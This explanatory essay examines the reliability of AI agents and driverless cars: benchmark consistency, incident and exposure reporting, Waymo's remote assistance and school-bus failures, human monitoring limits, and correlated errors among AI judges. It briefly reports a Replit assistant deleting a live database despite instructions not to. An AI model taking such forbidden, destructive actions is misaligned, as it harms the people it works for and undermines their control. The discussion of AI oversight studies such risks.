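An agent that failed every task would score 1 for consistency, so a high score does not necessarily mean good performance. Repeated trials also cannot reveal a weakness in a task that the testers left out.

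### Have agents become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two collections, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and others from 2026.

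Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The researchers measured reliability by averaging scores for consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well the agents predicted their own success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Agents often failed to repeat a success, even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the software allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they can do a task in more ways.

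The agents did get better at stating how confident they should be. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reported 90% confidence for every task, and succeeded on 90% of them, would be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence scores couldn't be used to identify the tasks it had failed. On τ-bench, agents generally got better at reporting lower confidence for failures than for successes, but they didn't on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

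The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. Newer models broke the rules of the task less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but the exact scores deserve less weight. Another language model judged the safety violations, and each set of tasks was run with only one design for the software around the model. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, so an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about six percentage points. Newer models may also have closed some of the gap between accuracy and reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra was very consistent on *Humanity's First Exam*, although answering a short question is much simpler than handling a customer's booking.

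The tests themselves can be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong entries in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, measured accuracy rose and the agents seemed much better at judging their own success, because an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Records of failures in use

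Some industries require failure rates much lower than any practical test could demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Such industries therefore rely heavily on investigating incidents after a system enters service, and Rabanser and colleagues want the same for AI agents.

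Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars. The rule originally covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 its thresholds have been closer to those for police reports. A fall in reported incidents after that date could therefore come from the rule change rather than better driving.

An incident count means little without a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which the incidents occurred. For cars the basic measure is miles, and no national rule makes companies publish them. Waymo does so voluntarily. Its data files give mileage by location and list crashes with identifiers that outsiders can match to federal reports (Waymo, 2025). Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving. They also want NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire crash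 descriptions.

To detect the hidden weakness in the example, outsiders would also need to know how many times the cars had met the relevant situation, such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane. The companies could probably count many of these encounters from their cars' logs.

For AI agents, data on both incidents and exposure are much harder to find. Some laws require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but there seems to be no public record of ordinary failures comparable to NHTSA's crash data. Rabanser and colleagues took their examples largely from the press. In one, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Nobody outside the company can say whether such a failure happens once in a thousand similar jobs or once in ten million.

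AI agents also have no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile driven. An agent may answer a question in seconds or work on a program for a day, so a count of requests would treat very different risks as equal. It might be better to count hours of work or completed tasks, and to keep separate totals for risky actions such as deleting files or sending money.

A human benchmark is still missing. Road-safety researchers disagree about the right one, and the two estimates of San Francisco's injury-crash rate differ by a factor of five, but researchers can at least start from police reports. By contrast, few employers publish how often their staff make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents with one another, so their results can't show whether an airline's human staff would have issued fewer wrong refunds. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced staff the same 26 tasks,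 several times each and in different words.

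## Is a better average than humans enough to justify trust?

An AI system's doing better than people on average is much stronger evidence for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis than for a passenger deciding whether to ride in one or a reader deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer. The city has to weigh the effects on everyone who uses its streets, while the passenger needs to know about a single journey and the reader needs to know whether that particular answer is right.

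### The public-health argument

The simplest case for allowing driverless cars is that they injure fewer people than human drivers do. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who made this case in the New York Times. The surgeon compares the situation to a drug trial, which researchers sometimes end early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. Crashes killed more than 39,000 Americans in a year, and they send about 10,000 people a day to emergency rooms. The surgeon concludes that expanding the use of driverless cars quickly is a public-health imperative.

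Schneier contrasts this with a passage by someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and who uses drug trials to argue the opposite. The writer argues that if a new drug had caused so many deaths, the authorities would surely have stopped the trial, and the company could not have replied that cancer patients would have died anyway. Several of Schneier's readers rightly objected that trials don't work like this. Patients die in many cancer trials, and researchers ask whether more die with the drug than without it. The writer's standard would rule out even a car that prevented 99% of deaths.

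The comparison with medicine has weaknesses on the surgeon's side too. Unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with a robotaxi. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and keeps changing their software, whereas researchers assign patients at random and keep the drug the same. Regulators normally approve a drug for the condition it was tested on. By that standard, Waymo's record would support its robotaxis on city streets but not on freeways, and it would not support Tesla's robotaxis.

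### Deaths, extra driving and drunk drivers

The surgeon's argument relies heavily on deaths, for which the evidence is thinnest. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with one death per 80 million miles or so for American drivers.

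Two crashes are too few to show that the cars are worse. At the national rate we would expect 1.6 deaths over that distance, with a 47% chance of two or more. The cars also look better than human drivers if the benchmark is the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, where humans were in a fatal crash about every 45 million miles. Raifman agrees that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear answer. Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Cruise's robotaxi, estimates that it would take about 2 billion miles. A car with far fewer serious crashes probably kills fewer people as well, but a single fault shared by the whole fleet could change that.

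Zipper's second objection is that cheap, pleasant robotaxis would lead people to travel more by car. In his example, if automated cars were 20% safer per mile but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. This result depends on the modest safety advantage he chose. If every car had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, as Waymo reports for its own, driving would have to increase more than fivefold before such crashes became more common.

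Zipper also argues that speed limiters, roundabouts and protected bike lanes would save lives sooner and at lower cost. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. He accepts that cities can do both, but worries that politicians will use robotaxis as an excuse to wait. These arguments are a good reason not to centre road-safety policy on robotaxis, but a much weaker reason to forbid a private company from running them.

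Another complaint is that the human average includes drunk drivers. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash 20 times as often as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 1.38 times the sober rate. A car that was 20% better than average would still crash 10% more often than a sober driver, so if mostly sober people switched to it, crashes would increase. Waymo's advantage seems too large for this to matter much, but another company's cars could beat the average and still crash more often than sober drivers. A defender could reply that people who have been drinking are especially likely to want a taxi, so driverless taxis would replace more than an average share of drunk driving.

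### When one group becomes less safe

Total injuries can also fall while injuries to some people rise. Part of this shift comes from robotaxis having no driver and often running empty. Koopman says about half of Waymo's mileage in California is with nobody in the car, so he expects robotaxis to harm only a third as many occupants as ordinary taxis. An ordinary taxi with one passenger half the time carries 1.5 people on average, including the driver, while a robotaxi carries 0.5. This would reduce injuries to occupants even if robotaxis drove no better than humans, but it would not help anyone outside the car.

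The conflict could be sharper in a hypothetical city where human drivers injure 1,000 people a year. Automated cars are safer almost everywhere, but on streets with cycle lanes they injure 60 cyclists a year, compared with 30 for human drivers. On other streets they injure 10, compared with 20. A tenth of the injuries to people other than cyclists happen on streets with cycle lanes.

| Injuries a year | Human drivers only | Automated cars everywhere | Automated cars except on streets with cycle lanes |
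|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 800 | 240 | 296 |
| Pedestrians | 150 | 90 | 96 |
| Cyclists | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 432 |

Allowing automated cars everywhere reduces injuries by 60% but raises the number of injured cyclists by 40%. Someone who cares only about the total would accept this, but someone who thinks it wrong to make one group less safe for the benefit of others would keep the cars off streets with cycle lanes, even though 32 more people would be injured each year.

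The cyclists can object that they bear the extra risk while people in cars get most of the benefit. Most cyclists also walk and ride in cars, so many of them would be safer overall, though that doesn't help someone who cycles everywhere. But the 32 extra people injured under the restriction can object too, and it isn't obvious whose objection should take priority. Either policy is far better than keeping human drivers, so this disagreement is no reason for a complete ban.

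Waymo's figures show no such harm to cyclists. The closest real case is children getting on and off school buses, though none of the known violations injured a child.

### Does a good record excuse a repeated offence?

Koopman's objection in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* is about responsibility as well as risk. A human driver who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, however well they drove the rest of the time. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and the company refused.

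Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at stopping for school buses. The available figures per mile don't show such a gap, though figures per bus encountered might. His argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the estimate, since courts don't excuse a driver for illegally passing a school bus just because other people do it too.

One of Koopman's readers replied that nearly everyone commits ten or more traffic violations a day. The reader thought that if driverless cars prevent many deaths and do worse only in a few rare situations, the trade-off could be worth it. This is a strong argument against banning the cars altogether. But Koopman proposes a narrower penalty, a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated offences could also bar the cars from the situation they handle badly. Waymo could then keep nearly all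 of its safety benefit. The drawback is that some passengers would travel in human-driven cars during the restricted hours, and human drivers also pass school buses.

An average based on crashes also leaves out other kinds of harm, such as an ambulance stuck behind stalled robotaxis. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman's warning that if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope with an earthquake, 20 will still be in trouble. Cars that all react the same way may do much worse.

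A much better average safety record than that of human drivers is a good reason to let driverless cars operate, but regulators can still restrict where and when they do so.

### Why one success is misleading

A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to know how likely it is to succeed at a particular task. People usually estimate this from what they have seen it do. This works well for judging other people, because someone who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly add.

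*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of how the same inference can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who correctly judges the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get only right answers. If the same user sees the second model solve multivariable problems and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds, a third of the answers will be wrong.

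To study how people make these inferences, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict.

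The researchers used that small model to simulate people's expectations of eight language models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, their expectations matched GPT-4's performance best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. If users required 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the eight. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place is weak evidence.

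A smaller test supports the idea that the problem is specific to machines. On chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence was a better guide to whether another person would answer correctly than to whether a language model would. However, only 15 people supplied the human answers.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested one likely reason: people assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. Other participants still expected it to. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates of the chance of success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a human.

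### Mistakes on easy questions

If machines never failed at easy tasks, people could at least trust them with those. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether any tasks were easy enough for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families to do without failing. They used addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. They worded each question in 15 ways and rated its difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail.

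The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's result, but Zhou and colleagues compared questions within one kind of task, such as additions with more and more digits. Human difficulty may predict the models' errors reasonably well within a task but poorly across a mixed set of problems.

Even so, the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which the models could be trusted completely. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It also almost never declined to answer, while early models often gave no usable answer. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more right answers, but also more plausible wrong ones, which people checking the answers often accepted.

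These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures by o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only as anecdotes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), a more careful follow-up, removed faulty questions from a set of simple tests and found that almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test. Judging by *Humanity's First Exam*, the safe zone has probably grown a great deal by late 2026, but models still fail some tasks within it.

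Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why such gaps in competence cause trouble. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and become more common when the person is tired. People who are bad at calculus tend to say so. Hospitals and casinos have built their safeguards around these patterns. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's errors are scattered almost at random across subjects, and that it states wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

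The claim about randomness is too strong. Zhou and colleagues found more errors on harder questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing the same few questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The errors have a pattern, but not one people would guess. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that people share some of the odd behaviour. For example, small changes in wording affect both language models' answers and people's answers to opinion polls.

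### Can people learn a machine's quirks?

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need a clear pattern of errors, which doesn't have to match the pattern of human errors. Its example is a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people know when to trust it.

In one experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, making one, three or five errors. The errors were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who saw errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who saw them on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors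 on easy tasks do not seem to put people off much more than errors on hard ones when the pattern is this simple.

People can also learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence. Over only 50 trials with feedback, participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) became better at judging when an AI was right.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems to either a person or an AI and told them each time whether the choice had succeeded. The AI was better on hard problems and worse on easy ones, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. At the end, 55% of participants chose this policy if the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 73% if it was presented as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a human-like interface makes it harder to learn what an AI does well and badly.

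*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how people's trust in an AI assistant changes as they move between tasks. The 240 participants used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. They completed ten trials per task and learned the correct answer after each one. They changed their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. Their trust also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant's final estimate was on one task, their starting estimate on the next was 3 or 4 points higher.

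Some carry-over is reasonable with real models, since a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others. It was a mistake in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracies separately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they are not.

Unlike ordinary users, all these participants got frequent examples from a system that stayed the same. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day, 1% of them concern a weak area, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong. The user will meet about one such error every 50 days, if they notice it at all. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, enough time for this user to see one or two. Robotaxi passengers have even less to learn from. At Waymo's rough rate in Austin of three school-bus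 violations per million miles, someone riding 1,000 miles a year would expect to experience one every 333 years.

### What calibrated trust would require

Trust is calibrated when a person's confidence in a system matches how often it succeeds in cases like the one they face. To decide whether to rely on it, the person also needs to know how serious an error would be.

Suppose a right answer saves an amount *S* compared with doing the job oneself, and an unnoticed wrong answer loses an amount *C*. Relying on the system is worthwhile if its chance of being right is greater than *C* / (*S* + *C*). If a right answer saves 10 minutes and a wrong one loses 90, the system has to be right more than 90% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes, the system has to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

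Now suppose a model is right 97% of the time overall but only 80% of the time when it reads charts. If each error wastes 90 minutes, the user would gain an average of 7 minutes per question overall but lose an average of 10 minutes per question on charts. The overall average, though accurate, is therefore the wrong figure to use when deciding whether to trust the model with a chart.

Users also have to recognise when they are in an area where the model is weak, and the model may not be much help with this. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to their success. Adding a misleading detail reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on problems the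 models had rated easy.

Someone who uses a model for one kind of work can measure its error rate on that work directly. By the rule of three, 30 varied test cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 10%, which is just enough for the chart reader. A task that requires 99.9% accuracy would need about 3,000 cases without an error, and a new version of the model might have to be tested again.

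Robotaxi passengers can't run such tests, and they seldom know whether their route has a closed lane or a stopped school bus. They have to depend on the company to know where its cars do badly and keep them away from those places, and on regulators to check that it does.

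## Can people or other AI systems catch the errors in time?

A company that doesn't know all of its cars' weaknesses can still try to catch errors as they happen. Waymo's cars can send a person a request for advice through a system called remote assistance.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle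 behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

The car had stopped where it should and sent a query about the right thing, but the human check failed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so other people at the scene did no better.

These findings are preliminary, and Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators have not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". If the video was unclear, Waymo needs to send its assistants better images. If the video was clear, the problem is more likely to be training, attention or time pressure.

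Neither a slow connection nor the lack of an American driving licence seems likely to have been to blame, though *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises both possibilities. The bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference. The Waymo assistants who may lack American licences work abroad, and the assistant in this case was in Michigan.

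### When a car asks for help

Waymo's remote assistants do not continuously watch its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer questions the cars send, and that the software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and the rest were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

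Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so its assistants had less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they were never idle. Nobody outside the company knows how much time they spent. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't tell how much a good safety record depends on human assistants.

Remote assistance can prevent an error only if the software detects that it is uncertain, requests help early enough and sends enough information for a person to judge the situation. The person must also answer correctly. If a car requested help before 60% of its potential errors, 95% of the answers arrived in time and 90% of those were right, assistants would prevent about 51% of the errors (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9). Even assistants who always answered correctly and in time could prevent only 60%, because the car would not request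 help before the other errors.

Some of the failures described earlier left little or no time to ask for remote help. Cruise's robotaxi began to drag the woman about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Waymo says its remote advice usually arrives within seconds, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), but that would have been far too late to prevent the dragging from starting. A remote assistant could not have prevented the impact in Santa Monica either. The NTSB reports that an assistant called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

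Uber's and Waymo's software sometimes registered uncertainty but didn't respond to it well. Uber's system repeatedly changed its label for the woman crossing the road, but these changes didn't trigger an alert to the operator. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep and only slowed down. Engineers have to decide which kinds of uncertainty should make a car stop or ask for help.

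All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is hard to guarantee, because a car usually asks when its own evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the software gives a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

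The car should therefore stay stopped and ask someone else, since waiting does little harm and driving on could kill a child. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, a "no" would have reduced it to 5%, which may still be too high. Waymo has not published how much weight its software gave the answer in Austin.

### Hundreds of cars asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Because cars wait for an answer, the backlog added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

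SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more serious disruption. It says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. But Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the figure of 1,500 may count stoppages rather than cars, or cover a larger area.

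Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. It is cautious for one car to wait for confirmation at a dark junction, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block traffic across a city.

The number of assistants needed depends on how many cars ask for help at the same time. Suppose 800 cars each need one answer, and each answer takes a minute. If the requests arrive evenly over a day, there is one about every two minutes, and one assistant on duty can handle them. If all 800 arrive at once, 70 assistants need more than 11 minutes to reach the last car, even if no other city needs help. A power cut makes a fleet's requests for help cluster, just as shared faults can make its errors cluster.

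Remote assistants may not be able to clear the streets by answering each car separately. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes in a commentary on the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to move them in a particular order. Missy Cummings, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), saw the incident as evidence that governments need to regulate remote assistance.

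Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog of confirmation requests, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Many of those in San Francisco were probably unnecessary, but the one in Austin was justified.

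### Watching for rare failures

Assistants who only respond to a car's requests for help can't catch an error when the car doesn't send one. A person could watch the car continuously instead, as Uber's safety operator was supposed to do in Tempe. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such monitoring often works badly. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any machine that rarely fails.

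Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't concentrate effectively for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills that they seldom use, so they are out of practice when they have to take over the most difficult problems. And if a computer makes decisions faster or better than a person can, the person may be unable to check them as they happen.

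Making the machine better can make the supervisor's job harder, because errors become rarer. Waymo's cars in Austin had roughly three school-bus violations per million miles. At that rate, someone watching one car travel at an average of 25 mph would see a violation about once every 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

Recent driving experiments have studied silent failures, in which a partly automated car misses a hazard and gives no warning. Drivers of these cars still have to watch the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. When a lane-keeping system failed silently, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

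Wang and colleagues then tested whether a windscreen display could help. In a simulator, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures involving hazards such as a road construction zone and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. No alarm sounded when the system missed a hazard, but the hazard might have no box around it, or the planned path might run straight through it.

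The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, which seemed to help them take over. Showing the planned path built more trust. A company that judged its display by how much drivers trusted it might therefore choose one that was worse at helping them notice errors.

The results are tentative because each combination of display and lighting had only about six drivers. The drivers also experienced six failures in one session, so they had much more reason to stay alert than someone who might go years without one.

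### Can a second AI check the first?

An AI system doesn't get bored and can check far more decisions than a person. Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers and review their code. A second checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the first.

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. For two checkers that each miss a share *p* of errors, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both.

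*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

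Models from the same company tended to give the same wrong answers more often, but even after the researchers accounted for this, more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. This matters when one model checks another, because a checker that reaches the same wrong answer will probably approve it, while one that makes a different mistake will at least disagree.

Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and people may choose them too.

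In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models judge models similar to themselves. They measured similarity with a version of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine models then judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

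Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, the more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They did not establish why. This similarity is a serious problem for plans to use AI to supervise AI, because people are most likely to rely on such supervision when models become too capable for them to check.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well several panels of models picked the better of two answers. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The researchers measured how much independent evidence a panel provides with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is now the average correlation between their errors. The table gives results for the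 same 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five smaller open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models were accurate, but their majority vote was hardly better than one of them alone. Adding smaller models to the panel of six doubled the independent evidence and slightly improved the panel's accuracy. The larger panel still did worse than the three leading models, because many of its members were much less accurate. A good checker therefore has to be competent as well as different from the system it checks.

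Even unanimous agreement among models can be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation. Kohli estimated that panels of people provided about twice as much independent evidence as the models did, although people also shared errors.

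A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of all questions.

Researchers can also look for contradictions, for example by asking a model about a claim and its opposite. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a mistake that models share and apply consistently produces no contradictions.

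A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model, including code and tutorials. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Claude at finding errors.

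### Choosing and testing a checker

A second kind of sensor can help a driverless car detect a hazard, but it adds little when the software detects the hazard and responds wrongly, which apparently happened in most of the failures that have been explained. Similarly, a language model from another company may not be an independent checker if it has learned to make the same mistakes.

A checker can also differ from the system it checks by having a simpler task. Software can verify a formal proof without being able to invent one. Similarly, a rule that keeps a car stationary whenever its software detects a school bus's stop arm could override a faulty prediction about whether the car is in the way. The rule would still fail if the software missed the arm.

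People are useful checkers partly because they tend to make different mistakes from machines, as the experiments with altered photographs showed. But they can lose this advantage if they see the machine's answer first. Consultants who used GPT-4 did worse on the task it was weak at than those who worked without it, so reviewers should judge the work themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

Companies also need to decide what a system should do while it waits for an answer or when its checkers disagree. Staying still was the safer choice beside the bus in Austin, but it blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. A car may need to move out of the way without going through the junction. An AI agent may need to pause before deleting a file but keep doing work it can easily undo.

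Companies can test human checkers by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. This would measure how often the checkers make mistakes and give them practice with rare situations. By the rule of three, 300 varied cases without an error would suggest an error rate of at most about 1%.

People can also test AI checkers with planted errors, but they need to count the errors that all the checkers miss as well as each checker's total misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of 300 planted errors. About 3 errors will get past both if their misses are independent, but about 18 will if their misses have a correlation of 0.56.
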